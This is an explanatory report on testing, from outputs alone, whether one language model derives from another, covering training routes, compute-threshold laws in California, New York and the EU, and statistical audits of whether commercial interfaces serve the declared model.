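# Testing from outputs alone whether one language model derives from another

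## How language models are derived from one another and what their outputs show

Model provenance testing tries to determine whether a developer built one language model from another or trained it from scratch. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training a large one costs millions of dollars, so many developers train an existing model further and release the result under a new name, sometimes without naming the original. The known model that may have been the starting point is the *source model*, and the model of uncertain origin is the *suspect model*. If someone made the suspect's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) by changing the source's weights, the suspect is a *derived model*, and both belong to the same *lineage*, the chain or tree of models linked by such changes. Testing is hardest when the investigator has no copy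 of the suspect and can only send it questions and read the answers.

Regulators also have reason to check whether one model derives from another, because some laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how a developer can take a model below the threshold and train it further with another below-threshold amount, so that the total exceeds the limit although neither job did. If the developer declares the jobs separately and does not disclose the link, an official who wants to add them up has to discover it some other way. The later job can also be the larger one. Cursor, which makes a code editor, says that 85 percent of the compute budget for its model Composer 2.5 went into extra training on top of another company's model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's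 Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*.

### Tokens, probabilities and weights

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Given any stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, which is how the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a language model. To produce an essay or a computer program, software repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text and has the model compute new probabilities.

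*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through a toy case with a vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the model's raw scores are 2.0 for *cat*, 1.0 for *ball* and 0.1 for *car*. A standard formula turns each raw score $z_i$ into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of *cat* to about 0.86, and raising it to 2 lowers that probability to about 0.50. By convention, temperature 0 means always choosing the most likely token.

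The operator of a service usually sets the temperature, so identical weights can give steady answers on one website and varied ones on another. A tester can work around this by sending the same prompt many times and counting which token most often comes first in the response, as Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) point out in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*.

The probabilities depend on the weights. These start out random, and training adjusts them after each batch of text so that they predict the text better. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights, and anyone who has the file can resume training from it. Ordinary training produces many checkpoints. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the later training stages of OLMo 2, a small open model, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 updates in some stages and every 200 in others. Each stage started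 from the final checkpoint of the one before. Some developers publish the final weights for anyone to download ("open-weight" models), while others keep them private and sell access to the model.

### Ways of making one model from another

There are several common routes, and developers often combine them.

- *Continued pretraining* is more of the original training, on a large volume of new and often specialised text.
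- *Supervised fine-tuning* uses example prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. Pistillo and Villalobos note that pretraining and fine-tuning rely on the same basic operations and differ only in amount, type of data and effect, so the boundary between them is partly a matter of labelling.
- *Preference training* uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and shifts probability toward the better one.
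- *Reinforcement learning* has the model write its own answers, then raises the probability of those that score well, for instance because a program has checked the result of a sum.
- *Merging* combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. The result has more than one parent.
- *Pruning* removes weights, or whole layers, that contribute little.
- *Quantisation* stores the existing weights at lower numerical precision. It may involve no new training at all.

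The full lineage of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, can be studied because its developers released the checkpoints and data from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, a second stage on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve skills such as mathematics and coding, and a third stage on long documents. From the resulting base, the developers made one variant that reasons at length before answering, one that answers directly, and one that went straight to reinforcement learning. For the larger reasoning model, which has 32 billion parameters (weights), the base stages took about 47 days and later training took about 9.

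The models' lineage is more complicated than that outline suggests. In the middle stage of training the 32-billion-parameter model, the team ran two jobs in parallel and merged the results. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that fine-tuning of the smaller direct-answer model began from a checkpoint of the reasoning model, not from the base model, so the two are not siblings.

Commercial lineages are harder to see. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 in March 2026 did not identify the model it started from, and a co-founder later called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. The base was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer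 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the base model, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, went through continued pretraining on mostly code, a shorter stage on long inputs, brief supervised fine-tuning and then large-scale reinforcement learning. Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, so it is a sibling of Composer 2 rather than its descendant.

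One Cursor employee attributed only about a quarter of Composer 2's pretraining to its base model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Most provenance research deals with models that have been customised much more lightly.

Two models can also behave similarly when neither derives from the other, through either distillation or independent training on similar data. In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student may pick up much of the teacher's behaviour, but the developer does not copy any weights. With independent training, even the same procedure run twice from different random starting weights ends at different and equally valid parameters, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains. Models with either history can still answer many questions alike, so resemblance alone does not show that one model derives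 from another.

### Why a derived model keeps habits of its source

Further training starts from the source model's weights and usually stops long before it has overwritten everything they encode. How much it changes depends heavily on the method. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after training, counting a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement and preference training left 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only about 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

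Supervised fine-tuning changes most of a model's weights but doesn't seem to erase most of its habits, which suggests that habits don't survive only in unchanged weights. Counting the changed weights doesn't show how far each one moved. A test that works from outputs needs the model's behaviour to stay stable, even if its weights change.

In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared the original Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They took the trained models' answers to competition mathematics problems and compared the two models' next-token probabilities at each token. The probabilities were almost identical at more than 83 percent of positions under one training recipe, and at more than 98 percent under a more conservative one. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the probabilities at many more positions.

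Those percentages make provenance testing look more promising than it is. The unchanged positions were mostly ones where the original model was already confident, and many of them held digits, operators and other parts of formulas. An unrelated but competent model would probably choose the same token at many of them. The pattern also does not hold for all reinforcement learning. *Rebellious Student* (2026) presents a method that changes far more positions. Tokens to which the original model gave a probability below 0.001 become the top choice more than ten times as often with this method as with the methods it was compared with.

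Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) found evidence in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* that habits outlast supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two instruction datasets, using three random seeds for each combination. They then scored every resulting model on 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, in which a number mentioned in the question pulls the answer toward it. The models grouped by pretrained base, whereas they should have grouped by instruction data if the habits came from fine-tuning. On a clustering measure that runs from −1 to 1, sorting the models by base scored 0.104, sorting by instruction data 0.028 and sorting at random 0.014. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. But 0.104 is a low score, and the groups overlap too much to assign a single model to a parent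 with confidence.

Nikolić and colleagues base their test on the same premise, that a derived model's outputs usually stay closer to its parent's than to those of unrelated models. They checked it on models of up to 4 billion parameters whose makers, as far as anyone knows, were not trying to hide the models' origins.

For a small demonstration in *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) put 40 randomly chosen multiple-choice questions to Qwen-2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned descendant, and Qwen3-1.7B, which they count as unrelated although it comes from the same company. The descendant matched Qwen-2.5-7B's choice on 32 questions and the unrelated model matched it on 21. Blind guessing among four options would match on about 10. Capable models often agree because they tend to answer correctly, so a match rate means little until the tester has measured the same rate for *control models*,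 models known to be unrelated to the suspect.

### What an investigator can look at

A *white-box* test uses the suspect model's weights or internal states, while a *black-box* test uses only its inputs and outputs. In an intermediate case, the service also reveals some token probabilities, which can help considerably. The tester may have different access to the source model and the suspect. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assume that the tester can read the source model's raw scores but gets only written answers from the suspect, roughly the position of a developer checking a competitor's product.

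White-box tests are much more reliable than tests based on outputs, according to a comparison cited in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), because weights are stable while outputs vary with sampling. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) adds that white-box tests may require a lot of computation on very large models. Their main drawback for an outside investigator is that the company has to hand over the weights.

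Tests also differ in where the signal comes from. A *watermark* is a signal that the developer plants in advance, for example by training the model to give an unusual reply to a secret phrase, or by biasing its choice of words in a pattern that a key reveals. Ordinary training also leaves a set of natural tendencies in a model, which researchers usually call a *fingerprint*. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) notes that watermarks need the cooperation of the model's creator. Editing the output can also destroy them. The need for cooperation makes watermarks nearly useless for the compliance problem, because a developer who wants to conceal that two of its own training jobs belong together controls both models and has no reason to mark either. A compliance test therefore has to rely on fingerprints.

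### Reading a test result

Black-box tests produce a number, and interpreting it requires a few statistical terms. Suppose an investigator has ten *probes* (test questions), each with two possible answers, and that an unrelated model has a 50% chance of matching the source model on each probe, independently of the others. The suspect model matches the source on nine of the ten.

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that the test is designed to reject, here that the suspect is unrelated to the source. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Ten coin tosses can fall in 1,024 ways, of which 11 give nine or ten matches, so the p-value for nine matches is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. This does not mean there is a 1.1 percent chance that the suspect is unrelated, because that chance also depends on how likely a link was before the test.

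The investigator evaluates the test on pairs of models whose history is known. Suppose four related pairs score 10, 9, 9 and 7 matches, and four unrelated pairs score 8, 6, 5 and 4. If the investigator calls a pair related at nine or more matches, the test identifies three of the four related pairs, so its *true positive rate* (or power) is 75 percent. It flags none of the unrelated pairs, so its *false positive rate* in this tiny sample is zero. Lowering the threshold to seven identifies all four related pairs but also flags one unrelated pair, which raises the rates to 100 and 25 percent.

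The *AUC* (area under the curve) summarises performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Here, the related pair scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible comparisons, which gives an AUC of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A test can have a high AUC but a poor true positive rate at the strict thresholds an accuser would want, so papers often also report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

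This result assumes that an unrelated model has a 50 percent chance of matching the source on each question. If unrelated models in fact match the source on 70 percent of such questions, nine matches out of ten have a p-value of about 0.15, which is only weak evidence that the suspect model derives from the source.

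## Deciding which relation to test for and what access to obtain

An investigator has to read the rule before choosing a test, because laws with computing thresholds count only some links between models. An official who knows only that two models are related can't tell whether to add up their computing power.

### What the rules count

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Continued pretraining clearly fits that wording. The definition does not mention merging, distillation or synthetic data. It is hard to read it as covering distillation when the student starts from random weights, because the developer has not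 modified an earlier model.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act almost the same definition, effective January 1, 2027. The original Act also covered any model made by distilling a frontier model, which it defined as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Lawmakers later removed that part, along with a minimum training cost of $100 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Under the amended Act, an investigator who mistakes a distilled student of a frontier model for a fine-tuned copy could therefore make a false accusation, whereas the original Act would have covered the student anyway.

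The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its cumulative training passes $10^{25}$ operations, and the provider then has extra duties, such as assessing those risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission, in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), sets out what to count. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its general rule is to include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, which it applies as follows:

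- If a developer starts from existing weights or merges several models, the computation that trained those weights counts.
- If a developer trains on synthetic data that is not publicly available, the computation that generated the data counts, even for discarded samples. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps 10 has to count all 100.
- The computation that generated publicly available synthetic data does not count.
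- In distillation, the computation that trained the teacher does not count.

A developer who trains a student on a teacher's private answers counts the cost of producing the answers but not of training the teacher.

It also matters who did the later training. When one provider keeps working on a model after the main pretraining run, the European Commission treats everything that follows as part of the same model. When a different company modifies the model, that company normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used for the original. If a company downloads a model that took $8\times10^{24}$ operations and adds $3\times10^{24}$, it has added 37.5 percent and becomes a provider, and the total of $1.1\times10^{25}$ is above the systemic-risk threshold. Cursor added 85 percent of the total computation in Composer 2.5, which would put it well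 above the one-third mark.

The American laws are less clear about models that two companies trained in turn. Both states define a *frontier developer* as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power to train the model. If a company adds $3\times10^{25}$ operations to another firm's $8\times10^{25}$, the total for the resulting model is above $10^{26}$, but the company used much less than that, and lawyers could argue either way about whether it is a frontier developer. New York's definition of "person" includes a group of persons acting in concert, which might cover two firms that agreed to split the work. This uncertainty does not arise if one developer did all the training.

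### One example, several possible totals

Suppose one developer declares three training jobs. Job A uses $5\times10^{25}$ operations, and jobs B and C use $3\times10^{25}$ each, so each job is well below $10^{26}$. The total compute behind models B and C depends on which weights those jobs started from.

| Where the jobs started | Total behind B | Total behind C | Above $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
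| B and C both from A | $8\times10^{25}$ | $8\times10^{25}$ | Neither |
| B from A, C from B | $8\times10^{25}$ | $1.1\times10^{26}$ | C |
| C from A, B from C | $1.1\times10^{26}$ | $8\times10^{25}$ | B |
| B from A, C from random weights | $8\times10^{25}$ | $3\times10^{25}$ | Neither |

Evidence that B and C are related rules out only the last of these histories. The official still doesn't know whether either model is above the threshold and, if so, which one.

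Even knowing that C descends from job B may not be enough, because C could have started from a checkpoint saved partway through it. If C branched off after a fraction $f$ of job B, its total in units of $10^{25}$ is $5+3f+3$, which exceeds 10 only if

$$f > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

A developer who branched off halfway through job B would have a total of $9.5\times10^{25}$ and would owe nothing under the Californian count.

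A developer can also cross the threshold by merging models. If B and C both start from A and the developer then averages their weights, the merged model draws on all three training jobs, which total $1.1\times10^{26}$ operations with A counted once. The European guidelines count the computation behind merged weights. Under California's definition, whether it counts depends on the phrase "other material modifications".

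Distillation can mislead an investigator in the opposite direction. Suppose C starts from A and then trains on B's answers. C may resemble B much more than an ordinary sibling would, even though its weights include none of the training from job B. The Commission would count the compute used to generate the answers if they were private, but not the compute used to train B.

In the EU, job A alone would be above the threshold, so the example works there only if every figure is divided by ten. Even then, the result could differ from California's. The Commission treats one provider's later work on a pretraining run as the same model, so it could argue that A, B and C together total $1.1\times10^{25}$ operations even if B and C are siblings. The developer could reply that job B contributed nothing to C's capabilities. The guidelines do not work through this case. If the Commission's argument succeeded,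 evidence of a common ancestor would be enough, and the order of the jobs would not matter.

The size of each job can also be disputed. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent in the provider's best judgement. If a provider estimates $1.1\times10^{25}$, the true figure could be as low as $7.7\times10^{24}$, so the total might still be uncertain even after the chain of descent is proven.

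### Turning the legal question into hypotheses

An investigator can test several different claims about B and C:

- *Independence*: neither model's weights owe anything to the other's, or to a shared ancestor.
- *Common ancestor*: both started from A or another earlier model, and neither includes the other's own training job.
- *Direct descent*: C started from B's finished weights, or B from C's.
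- *Descent through a particular job*: C's history includes job B, or enough of it to matter, whatever came in between.

A rule about cumulative computing power usually depends on the last of these. Most published tests take independence as the null hypothesis, which suits a company that suspects a stranger of copying its model but is much less useful to an official when one developer made all the models and may readily admit that B and C both come from A. The useful null hypothesis there is that C branched off before job B, or too early in it to cross the threshold.

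Changing the null hypothesis also changes which models make good controls. Suppose C gives the same answer as B on 80 of 100 questions, while unrelated models do so on about 40. Independence then looks very unlikely. But if three other models that started from A and never went through job B match B on 78, 81 and 83 questions, C's 80 matches are no evidence that C went through job B. An official may have to ask the developer for these sibling models, since nobody else may have any.

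Researchers often use a broader definition of "related" than the law does. Zhang and colleagues call two models related if they are identical or linked by derivation. Their main benchmark has seven groups of eight models each, and a source and suspect from the same group count as a correct match whichever came first. A high score on that benchmark therefore shows that a method can recognise families, but not that it can tell which of two members came first.

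### Why a similarity score cannot give direction

If B matches C on 80 of 100 questions, C matches B on the same 80. The score is therefore symmetric, $s(B,C)=s(C,B)$, and a rule based only on this score can't distinguish "C came from B" from "B came from C". The score also can't rule out that B and C are siblings, because two lightly trained children of the same model may be more alike than a parent and its heavily trained child.

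An asymmetric score does not establish which model derives from the other. Zhang and colleagues' method selects questions using the source model's answers, so swapping source and suspect changes the questions and probably the score. The difference reflects the choice of questions, and the benchmark provides no evidence that it is related to the order of training.

Comparing three models, A, B and C, can help show whether B and C are parent and child or siblings, if the investigator knows that A came first. Suppose each training job changes the answers to about ten questions in 100, and later jobs rarely undo earlier changes. In a chain from A to B to C, A and C would be the least similar pair, with perhaps 80 matching answers against 90 for each neighbouring pair. If B and C were siblings, each derived directly from A, they would be the least similar pair. This reasoning is fragile because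 siblings trained on the same data, such as a collection of computer code, may change in the same ways and look like parent and child.

Dates can rule out some histories. If B was finished before job C began, B cannot descend from C. Dated answers saved from a public service may help establish that B was finished first. But these dates don't show whether C started from A or from B.

A trace that only job B could have left would be much stronger evidence. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and a model tends to retain slight signs of the order in which it saw the examples. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests for those signs and notes that the test can use the order within a single phase of training. If C branched off from A, it never saw job B's training order. An investigator could also restrict the test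 to the last third of job B. A positive result there would place the branching point after the two-thirds mark in the example, but the test would be weaker because it would use fewer training examples.

This method needs more work before it can serve as a compliance test. When they queried suspect models, Kuditipudi and colleagues looked for traces of the order of pretraining data, and a shorter, later training job may leave a fainter trace. A positive result also would not exclude distillation. Their null hypothesis is that the models are independent in every way, and a model trained on B's answers might pick up signs of B's training order without inheriting B's weights.

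### What access to ask for

Unlike a company checking for copies of its own model, an official examining separately declared training jobs may control neither the source model nor the suspected derivative. The developer holds both sets of weights and all the training records, so the tests the official can run depend on what they can obtain from the developer.

The European Commission has the clearest powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to request information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also cover general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. A model usually counts as general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ operations, so the Commission can question a developer even if all its declared training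 runs fall below $10^{25}$.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an approach in California in which companies disclose evidence about their safety practices and government bodies check their claims. Under California law, a frontier developer must publish a report with a new model that covers matters such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but the report need not give the model's parent or total computing power. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and aim for ones that people outside the company can verify.

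New York's law gives officials more power to ask about lineage. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must file a disclosure statement with a state office. The listed contents are mostly names, addresses and owners, but the office can require other information and write further rules. That power seems to cover asking which checkpoint each model started from. A developer that submits false information can face a penalty of $1,000 for each day it goes uncorrected.

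The reporting duties in both American laws are circular here. They apply to frontier developers, and a company that hides the link between B and C may have no other model above $10^{26}$. It would then not have to report to the state until someone had shown that it was a frontier developer.

The table sets out what each kind of access allows. Several kinds can be combined.

| Access | Tests it permits | How a regulator could obtain it |
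|---|---|---|
| Text only: the suspect's written answers | Comparing chosen answers or next tokens with those of the source; estimating token probabilities by repeated sampling | An ordinary account for a public service; consent or an order for an unreleased model |
| The suspect's token probabilities | Finer comparisons with the source; the training-order test with less sampling | From the interface if it shows them; otherwise the EU's evaluation power is the most likely basis |
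| The source's weights | Choosing probes from the source's raw scores; unlimited private queries to the source | Download if public; otherwise an EU evaluation, or supervised tests on the developer's computers |
| The source's training transcript (which examples it saw, in what order) | The training-order test, possibly for one job | An EU information request; in New York, perhaps a new reporting rule |
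| Passively collected text that the suspect wrote | Looking for traces of the source's training without querying the suspect | Public text needs no special power, but the tests also need the source's transcript, and some need a checkpoint for retraining |

The option in the last row is useful when a developer might recognise test questions and change the answers. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two such methods. Searching the text for overlaps with the source's training examples needed several hundred thousand tokens to be reliable, even when nobody had altered the source. Retraining copies of the source on reshuffled data can work with a few hundred tokens, but the investigator needs the training data and enough computing power to repeat the last part of the training run. For both methods, the investigator must already know that the suspect produced the text.

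Developers may resist handing over a full transcript, which can reveal trade secrets or expose them to copyright claims. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the relative order of Wikipedia documents. For the A/B/C dispute, that part has to come from job B, because the order of documents in job A would show up the same way in C whether or not C derives from B.

An authority that can demand a transcript can also demand the configuration file that names C's starting checkpoint, or the weights of all three models. Those records are much more direct evidence of which model derives from which than answers to test questions are. Output tests are most useful before such a demand, to help an official decide which developer to ask, and afterwards, to check the records.

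That check matters because the developer under suspicion supplies the transcript, and a transcript with a scrambled order would produce a negative result for C even if C had gone through all of job B. The investigator should therefore run the training-order test on B first. If B shows no trace of its own supposed training order, a negative result for C is uninformative.

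## Checking that the interface serves the declared model

A black-box test measures whatever system answers the queries. If a developer declares model C, but its website sends some queries to another model or adds hidden instructions to every query, a lineage test on the website's answers may reveal little about C. Before testing lineage, an investigator should therefore compare the interface's answers with those of a *reference copy*, a copy of the declared checkpoint that the investigator has reason to trust.

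### The 2026 routing allegations

In September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused two Chinese companies of answering customers with Claude instead of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and showed the replies to people who thought they were using Kimi. DeepSeek allegedly searched incoming requests for text that identified coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, then relayed the requests of some of those tools' users.

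Anthropic also alleges that both companies trained on the exchanges, but that is separate from which model answered the customer. It accuses a third company, Xiaomi, of replaying customers' sessions through Claude to produce training data. It found no sign that Xiaomi showed Claude's answers to its users, so tests of Xiaomi's interface would still have reached Xiaomi's model.

The evidence comes from traffic Anthropic received, and consists of counts of requests and accounts and descriptions of customers' material in the traffic, such as a Chinese state-owned company's internal code. Anthropic did not compare the public answers of Kimi or DeepSeek with those of a reference copy. Its reports on the two cases don't explain how it traced the traffic to the companies, and it competes with both. 林 (2026) reports in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and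 DeepSeek did not answer an enquiry sent outside office hours. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cites unnamed people who say China's internet regulator then began investigating both companies. Dellinger (2026) writes in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims They Route Requests* that the regulator had questioned executives from several Chinese laboratories before narrowing its inquiry to these two.

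If the allegation is right, an investigator who collected "Kimi" answers from Moonshot's service to test whether Cursor's Composer 2 came from Kimi could have collected some of Claude's answers instead. The investigator can avoid this problem by downloading the public weights of Kimi K2.5 and querying them directly. If a model's weights are private, the investigator has to test the interface.

### Model Equality Testing

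Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of text. The investigator chooses some prompts and samples completions from the reference copy and the interface with the same settings. Let $P(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the reference copy completes prompt $x$ with text $y$, and $Q(y\mid x)$ the same probability for the interface. The null hypothesis is that $P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x)$ for all the chosen prompts.

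Nobody can observe $P$ and $Q$ in full, so the test estimates the distance between them from samples. It uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which sets the similarity of completions within each collection against their similarity across the two:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

The function $k$, called a *kernel*, scores the similarity of two completions of the same prompt. Gao and colleagues tried several and got the best results from a simple one, which counts the positions at which two completions have the same token:

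$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length, and padding fills out shorter completions.

Suppose the reference copy completes one prompt with "the red car" and "the red bus", and the interface completes it with "the blue van" and "a blue van". If similarity is the number of matching words divided by the length, the two reference completions have a similarity of 2/3, and so do the two interface completions. The four comparisons between a reference completion and an interface completion give 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 0, an average of 1/6. The estimated MMD is $2/3+2/3-2\times1/6=1$.

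To get a p-value, the investigator can shuffle the labels "reference" and "interface" among the completions and recompute the MMD each time. If the two systems are identical, the real labelling should not give an unusually large MMD. The four completions can form two pairs in three ways. The real pairing gives 1 and each of the others gives −0.5, so the p-value is 1/3. With only two completions from each system, the p-value can never be lower than this, however different the systems are. With unlimited access to the reference copy, the investigator can instead repeatedly draw both collections from it and see how large the MMD gets by chance.

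In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking for a continuation of a Wikipedia snippet, and collected an average of ten completions per prompt from each side. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the median power was 77.4 percent against models they had quantised or watermarked. Power was lower when they compared characters instead of tokens, as an investigator must if the interface returns only text. In character comparisons with Llama-3.1 8B as the reference, the test detected a 4-bit version every time and a swap to the much larger Llama-3.1 70B 75 percent of the time. It detected an 8-bit version only 7 percent of the time, barely above the false positive rate.

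They then audited 31 commercial interfaces to four of Meta's Llama models, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Since a company might reasonably run the weights at either full or 16-bit precision, the audit flagged an interface only if it differed from both. It flagged 11 of the 31 at a stricter 1 percent level. Perplexity's interfaces failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed them all. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

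### Checking with one answer per prompt

A provider could notice someone sending the same prompt ten times and route those requests to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this repetition by sending each prompt to the interface once and sampling 100 answers to the same prompt from a local reference copy.

They score every answer using the reference copy's token probabilities. A token has rank 1 if the reference copy considered it the most likely next token, rank 2 if it was second, and so on. The score $s$ is the average logarithm of these ranks, so it rises as an answer becomes more surprising to the reference copy. The next step is to locate the interface's answer to prompt $i$ among the $m=100$ reference answers:

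$$r_i=\frac{1}{m}\Big(\#\{j:s_{ij}<s_i\}+U_i\,\#\{j:s_{ij}=s_i\}\Big)$$

$U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 40 of 100 reference answers score lower and 20 score the same, $r_i$ falls at random between 0.40 and 0.60.

If the interface serves the reference model, its answers are ordinary draws from the same distribution and the values of $r_i$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic, here called $W$, measures how far $n$ values, sorted from the lowest, $v_1$, to the highest, $v_n$, depart from an even spread:

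$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(v_k-\frac{k-0.5}{n}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

Four evenly spaced values (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give about 0.02, and four values of 0.9 give about 0.97. The experiments used 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT.

Zhu and colleagues also considered a provider that substitutes another model for only some requests. They varied the share of substituted requests from zero to all and averaged the test's power over that range, so a score of 1 would mean catching even the rarest substitution. Against 4-bit versions of three small models, the test scored 0.39 to 0.64, somewhat better than Model Equality Testing in each case. It was nearly useless against 8-bit versions, scoring 0.05 to 0.13. Hidden instructions meant to disable a model's safety training were much easier to detect, with scores of 0.86 to 0.90.

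Comparing ranks also avoids some false alarms over trivial differences. One commercial interface to Mistral-7B left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Model Equality Testing flagged the interface in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19 percent. After the researchers restored the space, Model Equality Testing flagged it in 21 percent. But the rank-based test requires the reference copy's token probabilities, and Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

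### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, compare facts instead of wording. Most models know the date of a famous battle, and no model gives a steady answer about something very obscure. In between are questions on which a model repeats the same answer, right or wrong, while other models often give different ones. KBF (knowledge-boundary fingerprinting) collects such questions in three stages:

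1. The reference model proposes facts with numerical answers. The auditor asks about each one several times, with different prompts or settings, and keeps those on which the answer never changes.
2. The auditor asks the reference model the surviving questions again, counts how often it contradicts its earlier answers, and calculates a 99 percent upper confidence limit, $p_0$, on that error rate.
3. The auditor puts the questions to the interface. If $k$ of $n$ valid answers disagree with the stored ones, the p-value is the probability of at least $k$ disagreements when each question has probability $p_0$ of producing one.

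If the reference model repeats all 200 of its answers in the second stage, $p_0$ is about 2.3 percent. Eight disagreements from the interface would then give a p-value of 0.089, and nine would give 0.041, which is low enough to flag the interface at the 5 percent level. The calculation assumes that errors on different questions are independent.

The researchers tested KBF on 16 commercial models, swapping each for others that were cheaper or in the same price tier. It caught all 155 swaps and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. They then gave five models role instructions, different temperatures and, in some cases, retrieved documents. In 30 comparisons, KBF again raised no false alarms, while Model Equality Testing raised 29. KBF also flagged seven of 28 interfaces run by resellers, including six that the resellers claimed served Claude. Fang and colleagues say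 it would take other evidence to find out why those interfaces differed.

KBF's tolerance of different settings could be a weakness in a compliance case. Only 12 of the 155 swaps were between models in the same family, and those models were sold separately, such as GLM-4.7 and GLM-4.7-Flash. If a developer served model B under the name of its lightly trained descendant C, the swap would be much subtler, and the two models might have nearly the same factual knowledge.

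### Why a failed equality test does not rule out descent

An equality test starts from the hypothesis that two systems behave identically, whereas most lineage tests start from the hypothesis that they are independent. A parent and its child are neither identical nor independent, so both kinds of test should reject their starting hypothesis. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B Instruct on only 1,000 examples, and after one pass through the data their equality test detected the change more than half the time.

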